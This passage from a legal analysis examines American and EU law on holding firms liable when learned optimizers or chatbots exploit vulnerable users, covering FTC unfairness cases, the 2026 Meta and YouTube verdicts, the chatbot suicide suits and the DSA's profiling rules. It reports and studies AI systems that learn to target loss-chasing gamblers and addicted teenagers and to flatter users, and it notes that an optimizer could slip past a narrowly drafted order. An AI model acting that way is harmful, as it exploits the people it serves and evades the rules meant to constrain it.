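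### How far the precedent reaches

Like Qchex, a firm that runs an optimizer builds a system and profits from its output without choosing each output. After *Neovi*, a firm that blames its model seems to have no better defence than Qchex had in blaming its users. Blaming the vendor that supplied the model wouldn't protect the betting firm, since both could be liable. The firm also couldn't argue that its gamblers would have lost the same money on a rival app, because the Ninth Circuit said that a company that helped cause an injury isn't excused even if someone else would have done the same harm. The FTC would still have to show that the offers led to extra deposits.

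Much would depend on whether the harm was predictable. A firm that trained a model on deposits ten years ago could plausibly say that nobody expected the model to find problem gamblers. That is harder to say about a model trained after published experiments such as the one by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to target vulnerable users.

But Qchex had far more warning than the betting firm. It received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. The judges didn't have to decide what happens to a firm that was unaware of the harm, and a later court could decide that their remark about knowledge isn't a binding rule. *Neovi* also involved fraudsters, and the betting case doesn't. That makes the betting app's causal chain shorter, since no third party stands between the firm and the customer,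 but it also leaves the FTC without an obvious wrong. Drawing cheques on a stranger's account is theft, whereas bonus offers are ordinary marketing, so the agency would have to prove that this use of them injures people who accepted them.

### Amazon and the boatload of doughnuts

In 2016 a federal judge in Seattle applied *Neovi* to product design. Children playing free games from Amazon's app store could buy virtual goods, and Amazon charged the account holder, usually a parent. The judge held Amazon liable without a trial. The finding on injury, quoted in Carrier Management (2016), rested on the millions of dollars billed, the thousands of complaints, and the time customers spent seeking refunds.

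An FTC staff summary describes how Amazon's defences failed. Amazon said its generous refunds had prevented any injury, but the judge thought many customers had never noticed the charges. Amazon said reasonable customers would see the risk and avoid it, but most had not known that a free app could charge them. It also said people like a smooth experience, and the judge answered that Amazon could offer one and still ask for permission. He compared Amazon's design with a slightly different one that had the same benefits, rather than with no app store. The same reasoning could help the FTC against an optimizer if a retrained version would serve most customers about as well.

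The Amazon court seems to have misread *Neovi*. The appeals court in that earlier case wrote that actual knowledge of the harm isn't required, without specifying whose knowledge. In the passage that FTC staff quote from the Amazon ruling, the court took this to mean the consumer's knowledge. The *Neovi* judges almost certainly meant the company's, because they went on to contrast firms that have bad intentions with firms that merely contribute to other people's schemes. A defendant could still use the discrepancy in its defense.

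The remedy was modest. The judge ordered a year-long refund process but refused the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum, according to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents' Permission* (2016). Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016) reports that he also declined to forbid future violations. The FTC would now find it harder to get even this much, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency had relied on for such payments doesn't authorise them. Unless it meets further conditions, the FTC may win only an order to stop the practice.

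### The doubt from LabMD

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow *Neovi*, and the main judicial doubt comes from a data security case involving LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer. In 2005 someone there installed a file-sharing program against company policy, according to Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific*. The FTC decided that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and ordered it to build a better security programme.

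In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's cybersecurity order against LabMD. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) quotes the court's objection that the order imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". An order to "stop exploiting vulnerable gamblers" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC could instead forbid bonus offers after midnight to anyone who has lost more than $200 that day. A court could enforce that, but a model trained on deposits might then send its offers at 11:45 p.m., or to people who had lost $190. Making an order specific enough to enforce may therefore also make it easier for an optimizer to get around.

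The Eleventh Circuit also said that the FTC must ground unfairness in a "clear and well-established" policy from the Constitution, statutes or judge-made law. Washington Legal Foundation (2018) reports that the judges identified negligence as the policy in LabMD's case. If other courts follow this reasoning, the FTC might have to prove carelessness whenever it relies on negligence, which would add a fault requirement that Congress didn't write into the effects test.

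The LabMD decision may not mean that the FTC must prove a violation of some other law. The judges only assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly, and as Alston & Bird (2018) note, they didn't rule on whether the injury was substantial. Manne, Hurwitz and Stout (2018) report in *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details* that one commentator saw the ruling as a long-awaited rebuke to the FTC, while Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog called it "quite narrow". A federal court in Idaho has since declined to require such a violation in the FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sells location data (Sherry Tseng, *Making Vulnerability*, 2025).

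### Is the gamblers' loss substantial?

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. In the 1980s the pest control company Orkin raised the fees on 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price for life. Each customer paid only about $7 more a year, but Orkin collected over $7.5 million, and the FTC found the practice unfair.

Suppose the betting app has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 regularly chase losses. If each of those 2,000 gets 100 late-night offers a year and each offer adds $9 in deposits, the extra deposits come to $1.8 million, or $900 a person. That would be well above Orkin's $7 if the customers lost it all. The firm would reply that a deposit isn't a loss, that the bonuses are worth something, and that anyone who bets has bargained for the chance of losing. To answer this, the FTC would need records of what similar customers lost with and without the offers.

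The FTC can find a practice unfair even when it harms only a small group. Beales describes a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray out hot fuel and start a fire. The accident rate was below 0.001%, yet the FTC found the company's failure to warn unfair because the injuries were serious and a warning would have cost almost nothing.

Psychological harm is harder to prove. The FTC would do better to describe a worsening gambling disorder as a health problem than as distress. Tseng thinks a claim only that a platform made people vulnerable would be unlikely to succeed. In the FTC's case against Kochava, the court agreed that exposing people to stigma could be an injury, but at first dismissed the complaint because the FTC had described only what might happen to them. The court let the case proceed after the agency amended its complaint. By the same reasoning, a causal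 diagram or simulation showing that exploitation would be profitable probably doesn't prove that exploitation is likely. The FTC would also want evidence that the deployed model exploits actual customers.

### Can people avoid an influence they can't see?

Gamblers can ignore an offer, turn off notifications or close their accounts, so Beales would probably conclude that the FTC has no unfairness case. He argues that if consumers could have chosen differently and didn't, the FTC should respect their choice, and that unwise choices call for education rather than law enforcement.

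Herrine treats avoidability as a matter of degree. Almost any injury is avoidable with enough effort, so a regulator has to decide how much effort it can fairly expect from consumers, given the limits they face. The case law leaves room for this view, since courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice. The betting app's customers don't know that a model picked the moment because they were losing.

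The firm could answer that everybody knows about targeting. Tseng cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 77% of Americans said they had at least basic knowledge of how companies use personal data to target advertisements. But someone can know about targeting in general without knowing why their phone buzzed at 1 a.m. Companies also weaken this defence when they block users' ways of avoiding the harm. Tseng describes a browser extension, Unfollow Everything, that let Facebook users empty their news feeds. Facebook threatened its developer with legal action and permanently disabled his account.

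Suppose the app did state under each offer that the customer had received it because of tonight's losses. The influence would then be visible, but people chasing losses might accept the offer anyway. If they did, the FTC could cite *Travel King* for the idea that disclosure isn't always enough for highly susceptible buyers. It would also have to persuade the court to ask what those buyers could avoid, rather than what a calm, average customer could. No ruling described here settles which of the two standards applies when the system itself picks out the susceptible customers.

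### Weighing the benefits to everybody else

The other 98,000 customers may like the offers. Say well-timed bonuses are worth $20 a year to each of them, or $1.96 million in total, and the loss-chasers lose the full $1.8 million. The outcome then depends on what the court puts on the scales:

| What the court weighs | Benefit to other customers | Loss to loss-chasers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole offer system | $1.96 million | $1.8 million |
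| Late-night offers to people who are losing | Close to nothing | $1.8 million |

The FTC has precedent for the narrower comparison. In International Harvester, as Tseng notes, it weighed the costs and benefits of failing to warn about the fuel, not those of the tractors themselves. But an optimizer uses one policy to produce every offer, so the firm may say it can't remove the harmful ones without making the rest worse. The best reply would be an experiment in which the firm blocks the late-night offers, or retrains the model with a penalty on them, and measures what ordinary customers lose. The extra revenue wouldn't help the firm by itself, since section 5(n) counts only benefits to consumers and competition.

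Some scholars would go further in changing how costs and benefits are weighed. One approach, which Tseng takes from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, compares them only within the group that suffers the harm. Under that approach, the benefits to the loss-chasers would be very small. Herrine would have regulators weigh money differently depending on who gets it, so a dollar from someone in debt could count for more. Both ideas would make a case against an optimizer easier, but neither is settled law.

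### Should the agency use this power on learned systems?

In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Selbst and Barocas argue that the FTC should treat discriminatory AI as an unfair practice. Civil rights laws cover particular fields and decision-makers, while section 5 also covers the vendor that built the system. The FTC need only prove that injury is likely, whereas a private plaintiff in federal court has to allege concrete, individual harm, as The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) explains. Selbst and Barocas recommend developing standards case by case, as the agency did for data security through guidance and published settlements. Their subject is discrimination, but the argument applies fairly well to exploitation, because a model can learn to do either through proxies that no engineer chose. The drawback is that when a company settles,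 no court tests the FTC's theory.

Herrine argues more broadly that nothing in section 5(n) limits it to protecting informed choice. Officials read it that way for four decades because they trusted competition to discipline sellers. He would replace this reading with an approach aimed at sellers' power over buyers. Tseng would go further and treat some of the ways platforms shape users' choices as unfair in themselves. But she concedes that traditional readings of the law probably don't allow this, and that the FTC would struggle to separate harmful dependence from the help platforms give, for instance to LGBTQ teenagers whose parents don't support them.

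Vagueness is a serious objection, and *LabMD* gives it some legal force. A company can check whether it billed people without permission more easily than whether its model exploits anyone, because courts haven't defined exploitation. The FTC could reduce the problem by announcing specific tests in advance, such as comparing the offers customers get on winning and losing nights.

The charge of paternalism is stronger in some cases than others. Beales says that only Congress should decide whether to ban products like fast food and fast cars, which arguably do great harm. A feed that people enjoy and would choose again looks much like fast food. The objection is weaker if the betting app's customers say the next morning that they wish the offers would stop. Herrine answers that regulators should identify what consumers themselves are trying to achieve and what prevents them. He adds that when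 regulators stand back, companies go on restricting people's choices, with less accountability and worse motives.

Opponents also say the agency would be overreaching. When the FTC first claimed, in a case against a group of car dealers, that section 5 covers discrimination, two of its commissioners dissented. Selbst and Barocas expect business groups to build on that dissent. They also discuss a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Courts have generally deferred to the FTC on unfairness, but Herrine warns that the current Supreme Court may not.

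Another statute may make an unfairness case harder to win. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, power over "abusive" practices. These include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests, which is close to a definition of exploitation. The power covers only financial products and services, so a betting or social media company could argue that Congress knew how to ban exploitation and chose not to ban it more generally.

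### What the agency has done since 2025

No court appears to have ruled on whether harm that an optimizer learned to cause on its own is unfair under section 5. The FTC has begun to ask companies for the kind of evidence such a case would need. In January 2025, it referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks and harms to young users. The FTC announced the referral but didn't publish the complaint, and the announcement doesn't show whether it alleged unfair design.

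In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable, because each company has to either describe its tests, which would reveal what harm it could have predicted, or say that it has none.

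## What did the American lawsuits over addictive feeds and chatbots prove?

In March 2026 two American juries held social media companies responsible for harm to young people. In August a third trial ended in its second week when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion. These cases show that a claimant can win a case over a product built to hold attention without proving that anyone set out to hurt its users. They are less useful for showing how to prove that an optimizer exploits people when no one has noticed, because the plaintiffs had years of Meta's own research and messages, and many people inside the company had noticed.

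| | Los Angeles | Santa Fe | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | One young woman | New Mexico | 29 states |
| Whom | Meta and YouTube | Meta | Meta |
| Main claims | Negligent design, failure to warn | Deceptive and unconscionable practices | Deception, unfairness, collecting children's data |
| Result | Verdict, March 25: $6 million | Verdict, March 24: $375 million | Settlement, August 26: up to $17.1 billion |

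### One woman's case in Los Angeles

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M., was 20 and said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial, according to the ABA Journal.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta took the jurors through seven questions, which in short were:

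1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have warned them?
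7. Was the missing warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, and they gave the same answers on the court's form for YouTube. None of the questions requires intent. Jurors could answer yes to the third and fourth on the basis of either knowledge or carelessness, and we can't tell from their answers which they had in mind.

A further *Verdict Form*, on damages, did require a state of mind. The jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, malice means intending injury, or behaving despicably in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Oppression and fraud also require more than carelessness. The Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that K.G.M. won $3 million for her injuries, 70% of it from Meta, and another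 $3 million as punishment, so half the money depended on what the companies knew or wanted. The jurors split 10–2 on the negligence questions, one vote more than the nine needed for a civil verdict in California.

The companies mostly disputed causation, which Thomson Reuters (2026) describes as the question of whether the design or K.G.M.'s own life and background had injured her. Her lawyers had usage records. BBC News reported that they asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a day when she spent 16 hours on the app, and that he called this problematic use but not addiction. The companies also argued that no warning would have changed her behaviour and that the content, not the "scroll mechanism", kept her there, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

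Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on June 9. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta had appealed by July 10. YouTube appealed within days. The companies object more to the legal theory than to the facts. A Meta spokesperson quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* called the theory an improper way around the First Amendment and the law that protects platforms.

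### New Mexico's 75,000 violations

New Mexico sued under its consumer protection statute, so, unlike K.G.M., it didn't have to trace an illness to an app. After less than a day of deliberation, the jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading consumers about safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), the jury imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, which implies 75,000 violations.

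The Associated Press reported that jurors found Meta's practices "unconscionable" because they took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. This is closer to a finding of exploitation than anything in the Los Angeles verdict. New Mexico's statute defines an unconscionable practice partly as one that takes advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity to a grossly unfair degree. That definition concerns effects, and it could cover the betting app's late-night offers. The $5,000 penalty would require more, because the statute reserves it for wilful violations.

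Much of the New Mexico case was about sexual predators. State investigators had gone undercover on Meta's platforms, which the attorney general called a "breeding ground" for people who target children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The state also relied on internal messages and child safety experts to show that Meta had ignored warnings. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about addiction too, but the total of 75,000 violations doesn't show how many involved what a feed had learned. Meta said it would appeal. In a second phase, due to begin on May 4, a judge alone would decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and what it must change.

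### The settlement that ended the Oakland trial

The states' case opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18 and was expected to run into October. Meta settled in the second week, so the jury never reached a verdict.

Reports of the deal give different totals, mainly because they count different things. The coalition's 51 attorneys general represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Only 29 of the states were parties to the federal trial. The three states missing from the coalition in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) are Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that amount to the coalition's $17.1 billion and gives a total of roughly $18 billion.

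Of the $17.1 billion, Meta owes at least $12.1 billion over ten years and the other $5 billion only if other major platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Meta put the conditional part at about $5.3 billion and said YouTube and TikTok would have to pay the same amount between them, The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) took its slightly lower total from court documents.

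The terms, which California's announcement describes as subject to the court's approval, change the product for everyone under 18:

- Teenagers get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit, and both tighten if other platforms agree to similar terms.
- Meta must block notifications overnight and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
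- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised.
- An independent auditor gets wide access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

Most of these terms limit how long teenagers are exposed to the optimizer but don't change its objective. Even the non-personalised feed is optional, and people who find the ordinary feed hard to leave may not be the most likely to switch it off.

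The deal also doesn't cover personal injury claims or those of school districts, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that the first school district case to get close to trial, from Kentucky, ended in settlements too, the last of them Meta's in May.

### What people at Meta had written

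The fullest public account of the states' evidence is in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on June 29, before the trial. Meta had asked her to end the case without a trial. A judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the other side's favour, so she decided only that a jury could believe the states.

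In one message, an employee wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement". Another wrote "IG is a drug" and complained that Mosseri didn't want to hear about dopamine. According to a 2019 presentation, addiction was common on Instagram and most likely among older teenage girls. Usage data showed millions of teenagers on the platforms between midnight and 4 a.m. in a given week.

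The most telling message about an optimizer may be a milder one, from an employee who had concluded that some users were addicted. The employee worried that "driving sessions" (visits to the app) gave the company an incentive to make the product more addictive. This was a warning about the objective, and the employee apparently didn't think anybody wanted addicted users. Internal research in 2023 suggested that compulsive use was bad for business. Of the Instagram teenagers surveyed, 56% found it hard to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. A system rewarded for this week's sessions could plausibly drive people away in the long run, against its owner's interests.

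Other documents look more like a plan. One recommended studying the biology of adolescence to guide product strategy and said that teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine "presents opportunities for us". The judge cited it as evidence of intent and held that the states had enough evidence to meet the highest standard in any of their laws. Evidence like this makes the case a weaker example of unintended exploitation.

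The states also had to show that particular people knew, because Meta argued that what some employees believed didn't show that its executives had lied. Emails about problematic use had gone to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with Mosseri copied in. Under questioning before the trial, Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. At the trial, Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta admitted publicly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

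### How the experts reached the jury

In law, general causation means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm in some group of people, and specific causation means that it harmed a particular plaintiff. In Los Angeles the companies tried to stop the case at the first step, general causation, by seeking to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on it.

In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl started from the rule that the judge decides whether an expert's reasoning is sound and the jury decides whether the expert is right. She relied heavily on a 2024 decision about a railway worker who died of lymphoma after breathing diesel exhaust. No study had established that diesel exhaust causes that cancer, but the appeal court let the experts testify, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished. The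 companies relied instead on a 2023 case in which the court had excluded an expert who relied on one drug trial, admitted that its result might be due to chance, and passed over human studies that found no link.

One of the eleven experts, Gary Goldfield, for example, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal, such as how strong it is, whether the supposed cause comes first, and whether more exposure goes with more harm. He concluded that the platforms cause compulsive use and other mental harm in young people, and he named likes, notifications, endless scrolling and algorithmic personalisation among the reasons. The companies objected that he had lumped all the harms and all the platforms together. Kuhl replied that a general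 causation expert doesn't have to identify which platform harmed which person.

She did exclude one of his opinions, that the companies "knew or should have known" that children were more vulnerable. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that she admitted ten of the eleven experts but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions. A psychologist could tell the jury what the product does to people, but evidence of what the company knew had to come from its own files and staff.

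The hardest scientific question was whether the harm came from the design or the posts. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that a lawyer for the companies said no study measured the features independently. Kuhl answered that many studies had found a link with poor health whatever the young people were watching, which tends to suggest that the common features are to blame. This is weak scientific evidence, because a study that doesn't record what people watched can't show that it made no difference, and usually can't rule out that unhappy teenagers simply scroll more. But it was enough to let the experts testify. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment in which two groups could see the same posts and only one had endless scrolling, and the companies are much better placed than a plaintiff to run one.

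Kuhl left specific causation to the jurors. She compared their task to that of a jury deciding how much an employer's wrongful dismissal contributed to the depression of a woman who was also going through a divorce. A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. The companies can still argue that plaintiffs' distress had other causes. In April, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

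### Was the recommendation algorithm on trial?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. The companies argued that it protected them because nobody would become addicted to an app without content. In a footnote, they mocked the idea that a "blank screen" could displace anyone's sleep.

Kuhl read the law more narrowly. Under her reading, a plaintiff can't recover for a company's decision to leave a post up or take it down. But the company can still be liable if its design was itself a substantial factor in the harm, even if a post was a necessary part of what happened, as long as the post isn't the basis of the claim. Jurors were told repeatedly not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In June, Kuhl wrote that there was substantial evidence that K.G.M. was "harmed by the design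 features of Instagram, regardless of any content", as quoted in OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026).

In the Los Angeles case, the plaintiff's lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithmic amplification of content, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. But the jurors had to decide only whether the "design or operation" of each platform was negligent. They may have blamed the algorithm or thought that autoplay and late-night notifications were enough.

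In Oakland, by contrast, Gonzalez Rogers had used Section 230 to confine the unfairness claims to filters that alter a person's appearance, the tools for limiting time on the app, and Instagram's multiple accounts function. The recommendation algorithm could enter the case only indirectly, for instance as evidence that Meta had misled the public when it denied designing its products to be addictive. So the jury couldn't have found the learned policy itself unfair under the claim that most resembles the FTC's unfairness test in section 5(n).

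The companies argued that the First Amendment protects an algorithm's choices as editorial decisions about how to arrange other people's speech, according to LexBlog. The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's curation of its main feed under its own content standards as expression. The Court expressly left open whether the same applies to an algorithm that responds solely to how users behave, and an optimizer that maximises watch time looks much more like that. If courts follow the distinction, the fact that nobody chose the policy would help plaintiffs overcome the speech defence, even though it would make fault harder to prove.

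### The critics' objection

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, has long argued that design and content can't be separated in this way. He reasons that endless scrolling through dull posts wouldn't addict anyone, so a lawsuit about scrolling is a lawsuit about the posts. On this view, plaintiffs have worded their claims to get past Section 230, and companies facing thousands of such suits will protect themselves by removing lawful speech or shutting out young users. Smaller sites, which can't afford a seven-week trial, would suffer most. Critics also worry about what counts as a dangerous design. New Mexico has asked for an order that would prevent minors from sending encrypted messages, although encryption also protects their privacy.

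The best reply is to compare designs while keeping the content the same. Suppose two versions of an app have the same videos and ranking, but one pauses after half an hour and sends no notifications at night. If teenagers sleep an hour less with the other version, the design caused the difference, even though they wouldn't have stayed up without videos to watch. This seems to answer the objection for autoplay, notifications and time limits.

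This approach works much less well for a recommender, whose whole effect comes from choosing which posts people see. When a depressed user gets more hopeless posts, the harm depends on what the posts say. A plaintiff could still challenge the selection rule, for example by showing that the system ranks whatever prolongs a low mood above everything else, but a judge who reads Section 230 as Gonzalez Rogers did may well reject that claim. As a result, these lawsuits have tested the recommender least, even though it is the feature that learns. The betting app would avoid this problem because the company writes its own offers.

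### Suits over chatbots

Section 230 probably gives chatbot companies less protection too, because the model, rather than another user, writes the replies. In the first major test, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google, which had ties to it, in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

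The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed that November. The plaintiffs say OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o and built it to keep people talking. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to that model in spring 2025. The company denies causing Raine's death, and says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. The cases were still pending at the start of 2026.

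A chatbot plaintiff has a large advantage over K.G.M. because the full conversation usually survives, so a jury can read what the system said and what the person did next. The transcript helps prove what happened to one user, but not that training taught the model to treat vulnerable people differently.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests and independent audits, and warned that such outputs might break state law. The letter doesn't prove anything about any product, but it gave the companies notice, so they would struggle to say later that they couldn't have foreseen the problem.

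### The same case without the documents

Much of the Los Angeles verdict could in principle have stood without the internal messages. Negligence and failure to warn require only a danger that the company should have known about, which published research or a letter from regulators can establish. But without the messages K.G.M. would almost certainly have lost the punitive half of her award, and because the jury split 10–2, she might have lost the rest.

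Without proof of what Meta knew, the states would have lost more in some places than in others. By Meta's count, thirteen of them required some form of knowledge for a false statement to count as deception. In Colorado, a company owes civil penalties only if it acted knowingly or recklessly. An unfairness claim could go forward without proof of knowledge or recklessness, but it would still need proof of harm, and Meta's files had helped there too. Gonzalez Rogers cited them, alongside the experts, as evidence that the design made teenagers use the apps compulsively. If a company never surveys its users, a plaintiff therefore has less evidence of causation as well as of knowledge.

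The betting app's customers would have more to prove. Scientists have studied teenagers and social media for more than a decade, whereas nobody outside the firm may know that its offers cluster at 1 a.m. Courts readily accept that children are vulnerable as a group, so K.G.M. didn't have to prove that Instagram had singled her out. An adult gambler would have to show that he was vulnerable that night and that the model responded to it. His best evidence would be the firm's logs of who received which offer and what they deposited afterwards. Unlike an indiscreet email, those logs would exist even if nobody at the firm had thought about the harm, but he could use them only if the firm had kept them and a court ordered it to hand them over.

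## How do European limits on profiling and platform design work without proof of intent?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets regulators skip most of what the betting app's customers would have to prove in an American court. Some articles forbid platforms to use certain data about people, so using the data is a breach regardless of the outcome. Others require the largest platforms to look for harm their systems might cause and to reduce it, so a platform is in breach if it searches carelessly or does too little about what it finds. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to exploit its users. But the rules about data become much harder to apply when a model has inferred on its own who is vulnerable.

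### Banning the data

Three articles restrict profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person:

| Article | Who must comply | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26(3) | Online platforms, except small firms | No advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation |
| 28(2) | Online platforms, except small firms | No advertisements based on profiling for users the platform is reasonably certain are minors |
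| 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Each recommender must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling |

Under the two advertising rules, a regulator has to show which data the platform used to choose an advertisement, but not that the advertisement changed anyone's behaviour or cost anyone money. The reason is in recital 69, one of the explanatory notes that open the law. In the text published by the Council of the EU, it warns that advertisements optimised to match people's interests may also "appeal to their vulnerabilities". The ban on using sensitive data, in Article 26(3), has no exception for consent. This makes it stricter than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which generally allows a company to use health data if the person explicitly consents.

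The rule on minors does depend on what the company knows. It applies only when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and Article 28(3) adds that platforms needn't process extra data to find out. A platform that has never estimated ages can probably keep profiling a 14-year-old who signed up as a 30-year-old. If its model has learned to treat children differently but no one at the company has noticed, it isn't clear whether the company counts as "aware" that those users are minors.

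The two advertising rules also don't cover ordinary feed posts. When a depressed user gets one hopeless post after another, nobody has paid to promote those posts, so only Article 38 applies. The platform must offer an option without profiling, according to Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act*, an EU summary, but it doesn't have to make that option the default.

Almost none of the DSA's rules for online platforms apply to the betting app. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request, but the app creates its own offers. If the firm also advertised on Instagram, Meta would have to follow Article 26(3) for those ads.

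Some exploitation doesn't need a profile. A lender can place its advertisement beside an article about unpaid bills. Suppose 2% of a sports site's daily visitors are chasing losses, but 20% of those who visit between 1 and 2 a.m. are. A betting advertisement shown to everyone in that hour reaches people chasing losses at ten times the usual rate, though the advertiser selects only by time of day. An optimizer that tests which pages and hours sell best could find that hour without any personal data. A feed without profiling has a similar weakness if it ranks posts by how long the average user spends on them, since it will favour whatever people in general find hard to leave.

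### When the model works out the sensitive fact

An advertising model can respond to a user's depression even if its data has no field for depression. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU Court of Justice held that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, by comparison or deduction, get the same protection as data which state it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name isn't sensitive data in itself, but readers can often deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

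Two later rulings go further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), about Meta's collection of data on people's visits to other websites, the court said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never meant to find out who was ill. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though some customers were buying for somebody else. It required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer. Both cases concern privacy law, but Article 26(3) takes its definitions of profiling and sensitive data from the GDPR, so judges will probably interpret those terms the same way.

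It's less clear that the rulings cover a learned model. In all three cases, somebody could have looked at a record (a name, a web page, an order) and drawn the conclusion. In a model, the conclusion may exist only as a pattern across thousands of unlabelled numbers, and no person has ever drawn it. One could answer that if a model reliably treats depressed people differently, the effect on them is the same as if someone had deduced their condition. Recital 69 gives this some support, because it extends the ban to profiling categories based on sensitive data. But a "category" sounds like a group that somebody has defined. Nearly all behavioural data also correlate with health to some degree, so a broad reading could ban almost all profiled advertising, which the legislators evidently chose not to do.

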